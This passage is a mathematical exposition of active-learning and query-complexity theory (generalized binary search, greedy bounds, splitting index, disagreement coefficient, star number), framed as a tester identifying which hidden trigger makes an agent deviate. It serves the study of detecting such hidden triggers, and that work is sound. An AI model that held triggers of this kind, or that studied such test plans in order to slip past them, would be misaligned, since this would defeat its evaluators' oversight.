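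The available tests matter in the same way when goals depend on several features. Suppose an agent scores each situation by a weighted sum of d numerical features and acts when the score exceeds a cutoff. Each candidate goal has its own weights and cutoff. The boundary between acting and not acting is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and so on. Crossing one boundary changes one goal's response, so k = 1. If features can take any value, c* = 0, because each boundary divides a very large ball of situations almost exactly in half. The bound is again about 1.71 · log₂ N, however many features there are.

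This result depends on situations with extreme feature values. If every feature must stay between −1 and 1, the situations form a cube with 2^d corners, and each goal might act only near its own corner. With ten features, this gives a trigger table with 1,024 goals, and the tester needs 1,023 tests in the worst case. But if she knows that every boundary passes through the centre of the cube, each goal responds oppositely at opposite corners, so c* = 0 and the logarithmic bound holds again.

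Prior knowledge about how often the agent acts can also help. Suppose each goal makes the agent act over one range of a quantity such as temperature, and no two ranges share an endpoint. A tester who knows that the agent acts in at least a tenth of situations can rule out any range that covers less than a tenth of the scale before she starts. For the remaining goals, c* is at most 0.8, k = 1 and λ is at most 0.9, so she needs at most 66 tests to identify the goal among a thousand remaining candidates and at most 132 among a million.

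### Split-neighbourly tables

Neighbourliness is often too strict when situations are built from discrete parts. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each present or absent, and the agent reacts if it sees any of its one or two trigger features. This gives 1,000 goals with one trigger and 499,500 with two. The tester can include any combination of features. Under every goal, the agent doesn't react to a situation with no features and does react to one with all of them, so c* = 0. But adding a single feature to the empty situation changes the response under 1,000 goals, the one with only that trigger and the 999 pairs that include it. So k = 1,000, and Nowak's bound is 13,144 tests.

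GBS does far better on this list, because a test can split the 1,000 goals that changed together. These goals share one trigger and differ in the other. If the tester leaves out the shared trigger and includes 500 of the other 999 features, the answer is "yes" under half of these goals and "no" under the other half.

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, turn this observation into a weaker condition. A step from test x to test x′ may change any number of goals from "no" to "yes", provided that every group of two or more of those goals has a test with at least a share α of the group on its smaller side. If such steps lead from every test to every other, the table is *1/α-split-neighbourly*. GBS then needs at most

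log N / log(1/(1 − β)) tests, where β = min{ (1 − c*)/2, 1/(1/α + 2) }.

The proof follows Nowak's up to the jump in the share of "yes" responses. If no test has at least a share β of the remaining goals on its smaller side, some step must raise the share of "yes" responses from below β to above 1 − β. More than 1 − 2β of the remaining goals then change from "no" to "yes" at that step. Nowak uses the limit k to conclude that few goals remain. Mussmann and Liang instead split the goals that changed, which puts more than α(1 − 2β) of all the remaining goals on each side. The formula for β makes this at least β, which contradicts the assumption that no test splits the goals this evenly.

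In the two-trigger example, the tester can split any group of the changed goals in half, or one against two if the group has three, so α = 1/3 and β = 1/5. This lowers the bound from 13,144 tests to 59. If all goals are equally likely, a companion bound by Mussmann and Liang limits the average to 26.3 tests, while the counting bound is 19.

For up to m triggers, Mussmann and Liang prove that the table is (m + 1)-split-neighbourly, so the guarantee weakens as m grows. Some loss is unavoidable. If there are m + 1 features and each goal reacts to all but one of them, the only useful situations contain a single feature, and a reaction rules out only one goal. The resulting table is the trigger table with its responses reversed.

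The condition also covers some of the straight-line divisions of points on a circle. These divisions forced Dasgupta's tester to query every point because some lines cut off only a single point. If at least a quarter of the points must lie on each side, the table is 3-split-neighbourly and the smaller response share is at least 1/4, which again gives β = 1/5. With 100 points there are 5,100 such divisions, and 39 tests are enough. The result requires the points to be the corners of a convex polygon. Mussmann and Liang give an arrangement of points that don't meet this requirement, where a test may remove only one goal even though the responses are well balanced.

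Their remaining examples are finding a hidden object by asking whether it is near a chosen place, and learning a rule that applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1. In all of their examples k is at least √N/2, so Nowak's bound grows at least as fast as √N · log N. Any k-neighbourly table is also k-split-neighbourly, and the two bounds are the same when 1/α = k.

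### Checking a table by computer

The coherence parameter c is found by solving a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities P, and each goal contributes two constraints that keep its average response between −c and c. To find k, the computer counts how many goals respond differently to each pair of tests, then links pairs in increasing order of that count until all the tests are connected. The count for the last pair linked is k. This is a small computation even for a thousand tests, which have 499,500 pairs. Nowak describes a similar check that tries different values of k by binary search.

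Split-neighbourliness is harder to check, because its definition covers every group among the goals that change, and the number of groups grows exponentially. Mussmann and Liang prove it by hand for each family. Removing goals from a family preserves any of these properties it has, but removing tests may not, because a path between two remaining tests may run through a removed one.

A tester who can write out the whole table can find out how GBS will perform without the theorems, by running the algorithm on paper for every possible sequence of responses. For a thousand goals, the complete GBS plan contains exactly 999 choices of test, and each choice requires at most one pass through the table. The depth of the finished tree is the largest number of tests GBS can need. The theorems are more useful for lists too long to write out, such as the two-trigger goals, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations.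 Even there, they bound only the number of tests, and finding the most even split among so many situations can be a hard computing problem.

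## Average cost, worst-case cost and the best possible test plan

Running GBS on paper shows a tester how many tests it needs, but not whether another plan would need fewer. That depends partly on whether she judges a plan by the number of tests it needs for the hardest goal to identify or by the average number it needs under a prior over the goals.

### How far the two measures can differ

The trigger table takes 7 tests in the worst case and 4.375 on average under a uniform prior. A lopsided prior can widen the gap. Suppose goal 1 has probability 0.93 and each of the other seven goals has probability 0.01. The tester tries situation 1 first and usually finishes there. The other goals take 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 tests, which add up to 34, so the average is 0.93 × 1 + 0.01 × 34 = 1.27 tests.

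The gap can also be large under a uniform prior. Identifying a straight-line division of m points on a circle takes m tests in the worst case, but Dasgupta shows that the average is only O(log m), because most lines leave many points on both sides. The tester queries evenly spaced points and keeps halving the spacing until she has seen both responses. Two binary searches then find the two places where the response changes. If the smaller side has ℓ points, this takes at most 2(m/ℓ + log₂ ℓ) tests. With 1,024 points there are 1,047,554 divisions, and averaging this bound over them gives at most 43 tests, compared with 1,024 in the worst case.

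Even the average number of tests can be far above the counting bound. Suppose an agent deviates in exactly d of m situations, where m is at least 2d, and the tester can try only one situation at a time. She has to find all d, and no order is better than another because the situations are interchangeable. Dasgupta proves that she needs at least m/8 tests on average under a uniform prior, and the true average can be much higher. If the agent deviates in two of 100 situations, there are 4,950 possible goals and the counting bound is 13 tests, but she needs about 67 tests on average and 99 in the worst case.

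### How close the greedy rule comes

GBS adapts easily to a prior: the tester splits the total probability of the remaining goals instead of their number. Let Q* be the lowest average cost of any plan, and p_min the smallest prior probability of any goal. Dasgupta proves that this greedy rule has an average cost of at most

4 · Q* · ln(1/p_min).

For a thousand equally likely goals, the greedy average is therefore at most 28 times the best.

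The proof measures each test by its *shrinkage*, Dasgupta's term for the prior probability the test eliminates on average. If a test divides the version space S into S⁺ and S⁻, its shrinkage is 2p(S⁺)p(S⁻)/p(S). Under a uniform prior, every test in the trigger table starts with a shrinkage of 2 · (1/8) · (7/8) = 7/32, while the 4-step detour in the threshold table starts at 1/2. A test's shrinkage never rises as the version space gets smaller.

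If no test has a shrinkage above Δ, every plan must be long. To see why, draw two goals independently from the prior. They are the same goal with probability CP = Σ p(g)², the *collision probability*. Otherwise, some test in the plan must separate them. A test run on version space S does so with probability 2p(S⁺)p(S⁻), which is its shrinkage times p(S) and so at most Δ · p(S). Adding up p(S) over all the tests in the tree gives the plan's average cost Q, because each goal counts once for every test on its path. Hence

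1 − CP ≤ Δ · Q.

For the trigger table, this gives an average of at least (7/8)/(7/32) = 4 tests, close to the true 4.375.

Some test must therefore have a shrinkage of at least (1 − CP)/Q*, and the greedy rule picks the test with the largest shrinkage. If CP is at most 1/2, the first test it picks removes at least 1/(2Q*) of the probability on average. Repeated cuts of this size produce the logarithm in the theorem.

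The best plan may need far more than Q* tests for the goals that remain, so when repeating the argument, Dasgupta compares the greedy plan with the best plan's average over those goals alone. If the collision probability is above 1/2, one goal is more likely than all the others combined, and the greedy tests may eliminate little for a while. But within roughly the number of tests the best plan needs for that goal, the greedy rule either identifies it or rules it out, and ruling it out removes more than half of the remaining probability.

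### Where the greedy rule goes wrong

Looking only one test ahead can take more tests than necessary when the goals form several clusters, each quick to search once the tester knows which cluster contains the agent's goal. The tests that find the right cluster may split the list less evenly than other tests, so a tester following the greedy rule runs them later. In Dasgupta's example of this kind, with N equally likely goals, the best plan uses on the order of log N tests on average, and the greedy average is larger by a factor of order log N / log log N.

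A skewed prior can do more damage. For any n ≥ 2, Dasgupta has a list of 2n + 1 goals for which the best plan averages less than 3 tests and the greedy plan at least n/2. A table with 41 goals shows how this can happen:

- Goal 0 never deviates. The other goals form 20 pairs, each with one red goal and one blue goal.
- The red test makes every red goal deviate, and the blue test makes every blue goal deviate. There is also a test for each pair, which makes both of its goals deviate.
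- Each goal in the first pair has probability 1/8, each in the second 1/16, and so on, halving each time. Goal 0 has the rest, slightly over 1/2.

The test for the first pair splits off probability 1/4. The red test splits off 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which falls just short of 1/4 because the list of pairs ends, so the greedy rule chooses the first pair's test. If the agent doesn't deviate, the second pair's test beats the red test by the same tiny margin, and so on down the list. Identifying goal 0 this way takes all 20 pair tests, and the plan averages about 11.5 tests. A plan that starts with the red and blue tests identifies goal 0 after two tests and averages 2.75.

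The rare goals have too little probability to influence the split, but the tester still has to eliminate them. Zhuo and Nagarajan avoid this problem by choosing the test expected to eliminate the most goals, using the prior only to weigh the possible responses. Their rule starts with the red test, which eliminates about 20 goals on average, while the first pair's test eliminates about 11. In 2025 they proved that the rule's average cost is at most 8(1 + ln N) times the lowest possible under any prior, however small p_min is. The bound also holds for tests with many possible responses, and for tests with unequal costs if the rule counts eliminated goals per unit of cost.

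The new guarantee is more general but not always tighter. Zhuo and Nagarajan also cite a bound of 2 ln(1/p_min) for tests of equal cost, where p_min is the probability of the rarest goal. This bound follows from the theory of adaptive submodularity. For a thousand goals, their own factor is 63, which is lower than the cited bound only if p_min is below about 2 in 10¹⁴.

Another repair keeps the original greedy rule but adjusts the probabilities. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, describe a rounding step that lets them assume every probability is at least 1/N². In the 41-goal table, raising the smaller probabilities to that level makes the red test's split slightly more even than that of the first pair's test, so the greedy rule produces the better plan.

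### Why nobody computes the best plan for a long list

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the plan that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-hard. Minimising the number of tests in the worst case is also NP-hard. Chakaravarthy and colleagues later proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the minimum average to within a factor that grows more slowly than log N for every prior, even with yes-or-no tests.

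The link with teaching sets makes this result less surprising. If one goal has nearly all the prior probability, the average cost is almost exactly the number of tests needed to confirm that goal. The tester is then looking for that goal's smallest teaching set, which is again the set cover problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee better than a logarithmic factor for set cover. Li and colleagues show that this limit remains under less extreme priors, even if the likeliest goal is only about N^r times as probable as the least likely, for any fixed r between 0 and 1.

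The problem may be easier with uniform priors. In *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, Adler and Heeringa (2005) gave an algorithm whose average number of tests is at most ln N + 1 times the best possible, and proved that no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best unless P = NP. The strongest hardness result that Li and colleagues cite for uniform priors, also by Chakaravarthy's group, rules out only approximation factors below 4.

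### A tighter ratio for uniform priors

Li and colleagues prove that the greedy rule does relatively better on tables that are hard for every plan. Under a uniform prior and with yes-or-no tests, its average cost is at most

(6 · log N / log Q*) · Q*.

The proof starts by computing the average cost one test at a time. Each test in the tree contributes the share of goals for which the tester runs it. For the trigger table, the shares are 8/8, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 2/8, which add up to 35/8 = 4.375.

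The proof then divides the tests in the greedy tree into balanced and imbalanced ones, with a cutoff that depends on Q*. Each balanced test provides at least a certain amount of information, and identifying one of N equally likely goals takes only log₂ N bits, so the tree can't contain too many balanced tests. Imbalanced tests form chains in which each test splits off only a small group, as in the trigger table. Ordering the tests in a chain is a covering problem, where the aim is to minimise the average time until each goal is covered. The greedy order is known to be within a factor of 4 of the best. The chains fall into at most log N / log Q* levels, and each level adds at most 4Q* to the average number of tests.

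For the greedy rule, no bound in terms of N and Q* can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. Li and colleagues show this by constructing tables on which the greedy rule does about as badly as the bound allows, for values of Q* from about log N to about N. Since Q* is at least log₂ N for yes-or-no tests, the bound also settles a conjecture by Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom that the greedy rule is always within a factor of order log N / log log N of the best plan.

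The guarantees compare as follows for yes-or-no tests of equal cost:

| Result | Priors covered | Largest ratio to the best average | Ratio for 1,000 equally likely goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | any | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 28 |
| Adler and Heeringa | uniform | ln N + 1 | 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues | uniform | 6 log N / log Q* | 18 if Q* = 10; 6.7 if Q* = 500 |
| Zhuo and Nagarajan | any | 8(1 + ln N) | 63 |

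For a thousand goals, Li and colleagues' formula improves on Adler and Heeringa's only if the best plan averages more than about 190 tests. Its advantage grows with N. These figures are all upper limits, and the greedy rule finds a best plan in both the threshold table and the trigger table.

Li and colleagues also use their bound to design a slower algorithm with a constant ratio. It runs the greedy rule first. If the resulting average is high, the greedy plan must be close to the best, so the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it searches exhaustively through the first levels of the tree and repeats the process on the goals that remain. For any α between 0 and 1, this gives a ratio of 9.01/α in time of roughly 2 to the power N^α. With α = 1/2, the ratio is about 18, which is worse than ln N + 1 for fewer than 24 million goals. The algorithm matters mainly for theory. If the Exponential Time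 Hypothesis is true, the algorithm rules out any proof of an NP-hardness barrier that grows with N for uniform priors, although Chakaravarthy and colleagues proved one for general priors.

### One plan for both measures

A tester can keep both the average and the worst-case number of tests low by alternating between a plan with a good average and one with a good worst case. She runs one test from the first plan, then one from the second, and stops as soon as either identifies the goal. Each goal takes at most twice as many tests as it would under whichever plan identifies it sooner. So the average is at most twice that of the first plan, and the worst case is at most twice that of the second.

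Szyfelbein published a simpler analysis for a single plan in 2026. At each stage, the algorithm looks for the lowest-cost set of tests that splits the remaining goals into groups of at most half their number. The plan with the best worst-case cost contains such a set, made up of the tests on the path that takes the larger branch each time until at most half the goals remain. The lowest-cost set therefore costs no more than that plan's worst case. It also costs no more than twice the best average cost, because at least half the goals reach each test on the corresponding path in the plan with the best average cost.

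Finding the lowest-cost set of tests is hard, so Szyfelbein treats it as a problem of covering pairs of goals, where a test covers every pair it separates. An approximate solution costs no more than the lowest-cost set but may leave groups as large as 83% of the list. Narrowing the list to one goal can therefore take up to 3.65 log₂ N rounds. The resulting worst-case cost is within a factor of 3.65 log₂ N of the best possible, and the average cost under a uniform prior is within a factor of 7.3 log₂ N.

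For a thousand goals, those factors are 36 and 73. Plain GBS has better guarantees when the tests are yes-or-no and cost the same. Garey and Graham's result on even splits implies that its worst case is within a factor of 2 ln N of the best possible. For a thousand goals, that factor is 14, and the average is within a factor of 7.9. Szyfelbein's algorithm also covers unequal costs and tests with many responses.

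### When the rare goal is the dangerous one

Suppose the tester uses the prior that gives goal 1 a probability of 0.93 but is most worried about goal 6 in the trigger table. The plan that averages 1.27 tests may leave situation 6 until last, because the rare goals are equally likely and the order in which they are tested doesn't change the average. If a plan averages Q tests, that guarantees only that a goal with probability p takes at most Q/p tests. A goal with a probability of one in a thousand could take 1,000 tests and add only one to the average.

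Using the average as a budget would be a mistake. If she stops after trying situations 1 and 2 and seeing no deviation, six equally likely goals remain, and the probability of the dangerous one has risen from 1% to about 17%. Seven tests would be enough to identify the goal whichever one is true, even if the prior is badly wrong. This is a strong reason to budget for the worst case in a single, high-stakes evaluation.

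The worst case is less useful for deciding which tests to run first, because it is the same even for an order that leaves situation 6 until last. A weighted average can give priority to the dangerous goal, because the prior need not express beliefs and its weights can reflect harm as well as probability. If each test of delay does 100 times as much harm when the true goal is 6, that goal's weight rises from 0.01 to 1, above goal 1's 0.93. The best plan then starts with situation 6, followed by situation 1. It identifies goal 6 in one test, but the expected number of tests rises from 1.27 to 2.19.

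On a longer list, weights like these may place some goals very deep in the tree, and the tester may have misjudged which goals are dangerous. She can guard against both problems by alternating between tests from the harm-weighted plan and tests from plain GBS. The most heavily weighted goals then take at most twice as many tests as in the harm-weighted plan, and no goal takes more than twice the worst case of GBS.

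## Tests drawn from a pool: splitting index and disagreement coefficient

Approximate identification allows the tester to name any goal that disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of situations. The situations come from a probability distribution P, which describes how often the agent meets each one. The tester can draw a large pool of situations with little effort and look up each goal's predictions in the response table. Only the tests she runs count toward her total. Responses are still free of error.

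Many problems in machine learning have this form. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other pages. A program can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each page to classify it.

### Distance between goals

The distance between two goals is the probability that they disagree on a random situation:

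d(g, h) = P{x : g(x) ≠ h(x)}.

Let each of the seven tests in the worked tables have probability 1/7. Threshold goals i and j are then |i − j|/7 apart. In the trigger table, goal 0 is 1/7 from every other goal, and any two of the others are 2/7 apart. The worst-case number of tests depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance ε | Threshold table | Trigger table |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1/7 to just under 2/7 | 2 | 0 |
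| 2/7 to just under 4/7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4/7 or more | 0 | 0 |

The trigger table takes more tests than the threshold table when the tester must identify the goal exactly, but fewer at a tolerance of 1/7. The number of tests for the trigger table then falls from seven to zero, because goal 0 is close enough to every goal on the list that the tester can simply name it. In the threshold table she still needs two tests, which leave at most three neighbouring goals, and she names the middle one.

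If some triggers are more common than others, the number of tests needed falls in steps as the tolerance rises. Suppose the seven situations have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%. With a tolerance of 10%, the tester has to try only the three most common.

### Edges and the splitting index

GBS measures progress by the number of goals a test eliminates. This is a poor measure here, because eliminating half of a thousand near-identical goals does not help a tester who would accept any of them. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* instead uses the *diameter* of the version space, the largest distance between two surviving goals. Once the diameter is at most ε, any surviving goal is good enough.

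A useful test may leave the diameter unchanged because several pairs of goals may be equally far apart, so Dasgupta counts pairs. An *edge* is a pair of goals, and a response removes it by ruling out either goal. For a set of edges Q, let Q_ε be the edges in Q whose goals are more than ε apart. A test *ρ-splits* Q_ε if every possible response removes at least a fraction ρ of the edges in Q_ε.

A set S of goals is *(ρ, ε, τ)-splittable* if, for every finite set Q of edges between goals in S,

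P{x : x ρ-splits Q_ε} ≥ τ.

Here ε determines which pairs the tester has to separate, ρ (the *splitting index*) is the progress that a good test guarantees, and τ is the probability that a randomly drawn situation provides such a test. The number of tests grows roughly as 1/ρ, and the number of situations the tester has to draw grows roughly as 1/τ.

In the trigger table, seven edges join goal 0 to the other goals, and all seven count if ε is below 1/7. A deviation in any situation removes all seven, but the absence of a deviation removes only one, so ρ is at most 1/7. It is also at least 1/7. Every edge has at least one end among goals 1 to 7, so in any set of edges, at least one of these goals belongs to a seventh or more of them. Testing that goal's situation removes at least that share.

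The threshold table has ρ = 1/2. With the edges sorted by their lower goal, a suitable test is the shortest detour that the middle edge's lower goal refuses. Acceptance rules out the lower goal of the middle edge and of every edge before it. Refusal rules out the upper goal of the middle edge and of every edge after it. Either result removes at least half the edges. ρ cannot be larger, because no test is guaranteed to remove both of the edges 0–1 and 1–2.

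Dasgupta also proves that every set of goals is (ε/2, ε, ε/2)-splittable, so ρ is never much smaller than ε. The two goals on an edge longer than ε disagree on more than a fraction ε of situations, so a random situation separates at least a fraction ε of the edges on average. If less than a fraction ε/2 of situations separated at least a fraction ε/2 of the edges, this average would be below ε. In the worst case, the tester needs about as many tests as someone who runs them at random, which is on the order of 1/ε.

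### The lower bound

If a set of goals is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable, with τ below 1/2, then some set of edges longer than ε is ρ-split by less than a fraction τ of situations. If the tester draws fewer than 1/τ situations, there is at least a 1/4 chance that none of them ρ-splits that set of edges.

In that case, every test in her pool has a response that removes less than a fraction ρ of the original edges. If an adversary always gives that response, at least one edge remains after up to 1/ρ tests. The two goals joined by that edge are more than ε apart, so any goal she names is more than ε/2 from at least one of them. To reach accuracy ε/2 with more than 75% confidence, she therefore needs at least 1/ρ tests or 1/τ draws.

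Dasgupta states the result for accuracy ε, but Duan's lecture notes, *Splitting Index* (2017), state it for ε/2. The difference matters for the trigger table at ε = 1/7. The edges between goals 1 to 7 still count because they are 2/7 long, and ρ is 2/7. Under Dasgupta's wording, the tester would need at least four tests, yet the tester can achieve that accuracy by naming goal 0 without running any.

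### The upper bound

A finite list allows a short proof, which Duan gives. In each round, the tester draws a fresh pool and runs the test that guarantees the largest reduction in the number of edges. If each pool contains a test that ρ-splits the remaining edges, k tests leave at most (1 − ρ)^k of them. Starting from |Q₀| edges, none remain after

k = ln |Q₀| / ρ tests, rounded up.

Eight goals form 28 pairs, so this gives 7 tests for the threshold table, which needs only 3, and 24 for the trigger table, which needs only 7. The pool must contain about ln(k/δ)/τ situations in each round for the whole search to succeed with probability 1 − δ.

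When the list of goals is infinite, Dasgupta first replaces it with a finite selection that includes a close match for each goal. The size of this selection depends on the list's *VC dimension* D, the largest number of situations on which the goals produce every possible pattern of responses. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound becomes D/ρ tests.

Dasgupta's full algorithm works in stages, removing all edges longer than 1/2, then those longer than 1/4, and so on down to the tolerance. After each stage, the surviving goals are closer to the true one, so ρ only has to be large among nearby goals. This can save many tests when the whole list is hard to search but the area around the true goal is not.

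Suppose each goal makes the agent act over a single range of temperatures. Very short ranges form a trigger table around the goal of never acting, which lowers ρ to about ε. But if the true range covers more than 4ε of situations, the goals within 4ε of it are (1/32, ε, ε/8)-splittable. These goals differ only near the two ends of the range, in bands that cover at most 16ε of situations. A random situation from the bands therefore separates any two of these goals that are more than ε apart with probability at least 1/16, so at least 1/32 of the situations in the bands each separate at least 1/32 of the edges.

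Before that stage, the tester has to find a temperature at which the agent acts. If the agent acts in a share w of situations, this takes about 1/w random tests. The total therefore varies from about log(1/ε) tests when the agent acts over a wide range of temperatures to about 1/ε when that range is very narrow, even though the list of goals is the same.

### Rare situations that make the search easier

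The tester may save tests by drawing more situations. Suppose 99.9% of draws are split equally among the seven situations in the trigger table, and 0.1% equally among three special situations. Each goal's number has three binary digits, and the agent deviates in a special situation if the corresponding digit is 1. Three tests, one in each special situation, then identify any of the eight goals.

With these situations included, ρ rises from 1/7 to at least 1/3, because every pair of goals differs in at least one of the three digits. But τ falls from about 1/7 to 1/3000, so the tester must draw 5,500 situations on average to see all three special ones. Without them, she needs up to seven tests, but only about 18 draws on average to see all seven trigger situations.

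In Dasgupta's own example, the common situations lie on a circle, and some goals make the agent respond differently only on a tiny arc. Rare situations form a second circle, which every goal divides exactly in half. Binary search on the rare circle shows roughly where the arc must be, and binary search on the common circle then finds its ends. The tester needs only about log(1/ε) tests, but she may have to draw a very large number of situations to find enough rare ones.

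### Diameter-based active learning

Dasgupta calls the algorithm behind the upper bound "hopelessly intractable", because it has to list a selection of goals that covers the whole space and keep track of all their pairs. Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, replace the list with random samples. Their algorithm, DBAL, uses a prior over the goals and the average distance between two goals drawn from it. It repeats three steps:

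1. Draw many pairs of surviving goals from the prior. Stop if their average distance is below 3ε/4.
2. Draw a pool of situations. For each one, add up the distances of the pairs in which both goals predict "yes", then do the same for "no". Keep the larger sum.
3. Run the test whose larger sum is about the smallest, and eliminate the goals that predicted the other response.

The larger sum is the total distance that would remain after the less helpful response. In the threshold table with a uniform prior, the 4-step detour leaves 12% of the original total, whereas a test in the trigger table may leave 73%.

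The algorithm uses the total distance between goals because the average may hardly change when a test eliminates some of them. If every two goals disagree on half of all situations and a test eliminates half of a long list, the average distance stays close to 1/2. The total falls to about a quarter of its previous value, because only about a quarter of the pairs still have both goals.

Tosh and Dasgupta prove that this averaged form of splitting costs at most an extra factor of order log(1/ε) compared with the original index. To show this, they sort the pairs into about log(1/ε) groups by distance. At least one group holds a substantial part of the total, so a test that splits that group reduces the total too. If ρ is now the averaged splitting index and π(g*) the prior probability of the true goal g*, DBAL needs at most

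(8/ρ) · (log(2/ε) + 2 log(1/π(g*))) tests.

The tester can name a goal far from the true one even when the average distance is small. Suppose 999 of a thousand equally likely goals are almost identical, and the last one disagrees with them in every situation. The average distance is about 0.002, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm stops before its first test. If the last goal is the true one, the tester will almost certainly name a goal that is wrong in every situation. Tosh and Dasgupta's guarantee for naming a random survivor requires the average distance to be at most ε times the true goal's share of the remaining probability, a limit of 0.00001 in this example.

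"Diameter-Based Active Learning" reports simulations on two kinds of goals. In one, the agent acted when a weighted sum of 10, 25 or 50 features was positive. In the other, it acted when a situation contained at least one of four trigger features, out of 75 or 100 in total. The paper compares DBAL with random testing and two other methods, and describes DBAL's performance as promising. The conditions suited DBAL, because each true goal was drawn from the prior that the algorithm used, and the methods were judged by the average distance that DBAL is designed to reduce.

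### Testing wherever the surviving goals disagree

A much simpler method is to run every test whose result is not already certain. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calls such methods "mellow" and those that look for the most informative test "aggressive". The standard mellow method is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The tester draws situations one at a time. If all the surviving goals predict the same response, she skips the test. Otherwise, she runs it and eliminates the goals that predicted a different response from the one she observed.

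In the threshold table, CAL averages about 3.4 tests over the eight goals, close to the 3 needed by binary search, which chooses tests much more carefully. An unlucky order of tests may require all seven, however. In the trigger table, CAL always needs seven tests if goal 0 is true.

Its cost depends on how quickly the disagreement among the surviving goals shrinks. Let B(g*, r) be the set of goals within distance r of the true goal g*, and let DIS(B(g*, r)) be the set of situations on which at least two of these goals disagree. The *disagreement coefficient* is

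θ = max over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(g*, r))) / r.

Strictly, the disagreement coefficient θ is a supremum, since an infinite list may have no maximum. If θ = 2, there is disagreement among the goals within 1% of the true one on at most 2% of situations.

For goal 3 in the threshold table, the goals within distance 1/7 are 2, 3 and 4, which disagree on the detours of 3 and 4 steps. The ratio is therefore (2/7)/(1/7) = 2, and larger distances never give a higher one. So θ = 2 for goals 1 to 6, while goals 0 and 7 have θ = 1 because they have neighbours on only one side.

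In the trigger table, every goal is within 1/7 of goal 0, and on each of the seven situations some goal disagrees with goal 0. If goal 0 is true, θ is 1/(1/7) = 7. If goal 5 is true, only goal 0 is within 1/7 of it and the other goals are 2/7 away, so θ is 1/(2/7) = 3.5.

θ limits the number of tests CAL needs because CAL draws each test at random from the current disagreement region. Suppose all the surviving goals are within r of the true one. The region then covers at most θr of situations. A goal that is wrong on more than r/2 of situations is wrong on at least 1/(2θ) of the region, so it survives m tests with probability at most e^(−m/(2θ)). With N goals, about 2θ ln(N/δ) tests eliminate all such goals with probability 1 − δ. This halves r, and the tester has to halve it about log₂(1/ε) times to reach her tolerance ε.

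For an infinite list with VC dimension D, Dasgupta gives the bound as θ · D · log(1/ε), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Random testing takes on the order of D/ε tests.

### The star number

θ depends on how often each situation occurs. A tester who does not know this can use the *star number* s, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* defines as the size of the largest trigger pattern in the response table. More precisely, it is the largest number of situations x₁, …, x_s for which there are a central goal h₀ and goals h₁, …, h_s such that, among these situations, each h_i disagrees with h₀ only on x_i.

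The threshold table has s = 2. Goal 3 can be the centre, because goal 2 differs from it only at detour 3 and goal 4 only at detour 4. The value can't be 3, because at least two of any three situations are on the same side of the centre's threshold, and any goal that differs from the centre at the one farther from the threshold also differs at the nearer one.

The trigger table has s = 7, with goal 0 at the centre. Removing goal 0 lowers s only to 6, because any other goal can be the centre on the six situations where that goal predicts no deviation.

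The largest possible θ is s. Suppose the s situations in the largest pattern are equally likely and no others occur. Every goal in the pattern is then within 1/s of h₀, but on each situation one of them disagrees with h₀, so θ is at least s. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* proves that no distribution or true goal gives a higher θ. If the definition of θ considers only distances above ε, the largest value is the smaller of s and 1/ε. If the tester can draw as many situations as she likes, the largest value of 1/ρ is also the smaller of s and 1/ε, rounded down. On a pool of m situations, the extended teaching dimension is at most the smaller of s and m.

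If a list's star number s is finite, the number of tests therefore grows only as log(1/ε) even under the worst distribution, whereas if s is infinite, some distributions require on the order of 1/ε tests. For the temperature ranges, s is infinite if a range can be arbitrarily short, but between 20 and 22 if every range covers at least a tenth of the scale.

### What the three measures miss

| Measure | Threshold table | Trigger table | What it depends on |
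|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, for ε below 1/7 | 1/2 | 1/7 | goals considered, distribution, tolerance, size of pool |
| θ, for the worst true goal | 2 | 7 | true goal, distribution |
| s | 2 | 7 | response table only |

For a given distribution, ρ gives a lower bound for every method and an upper bound that some method achieves, apart from the VC dimension and logarithmic factors. But ρ is hard to compute because its definition covers every finite set of edges.

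θ is often easier to calculate, but it describes CAL and not the best possible search. In the example with three special situations, θ stays close to 7 because these situations are so rare. If goal 0 is true, CAL will usually have run all seven trigger tests before it sees a special situation, while a tester with a large pool needs only three tests. Hanneke notes that bounds based on θ are often fairly tight for methods of this kind, but that the methods themselves are sometimes not optimal.

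The star number gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for the worst possible distribution. But it doesn't depend on how often situations occur, so rare triggers raise it as much as common ones. The earlier list of 999 triggers that each cover 0.1% of situations has a star number of 999, although it needs no tests at a tolerance of 1%.

### Finding a good goal and proving that it is good

So far, the tester has needed enough tests to guarantee that the goal she names is within the tolerance. She may find such a goal much earlier. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, distinguishes the *verifiable* sample complexity, which is the number of tests needed for this guarantee, from the *true* sample complexity, which is the number after which the named goal is within the tolerance with high probability, whether or not the tester can tell.

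The main example again uses goals that make the agent act over a single range, with all situations equally likely. The tester assumes that the agent never acts, then runs random tests until she finds a situation in which it does. She then finds each end of the range by binary search. If the range covers 10% of situations, she needs about 10 tests to find it and at most 22 more to get within 0.1% of the true goal. She can then also prove that her answer is good.

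If the agent never acts, the tester's first guess is right before she runs any tests. But proving that it is within 0.1% takes 999 evenly spaced tests, because with fewer, some gap between tests could contain a range slightly longer than 0.1% where the agent does act. For any fixed goal, the number of tests she needs to find an answer within ε grows at most as log(1/ε). The number she needs to prove that the answer is within ε grows as 1/ε when the agent never acts.

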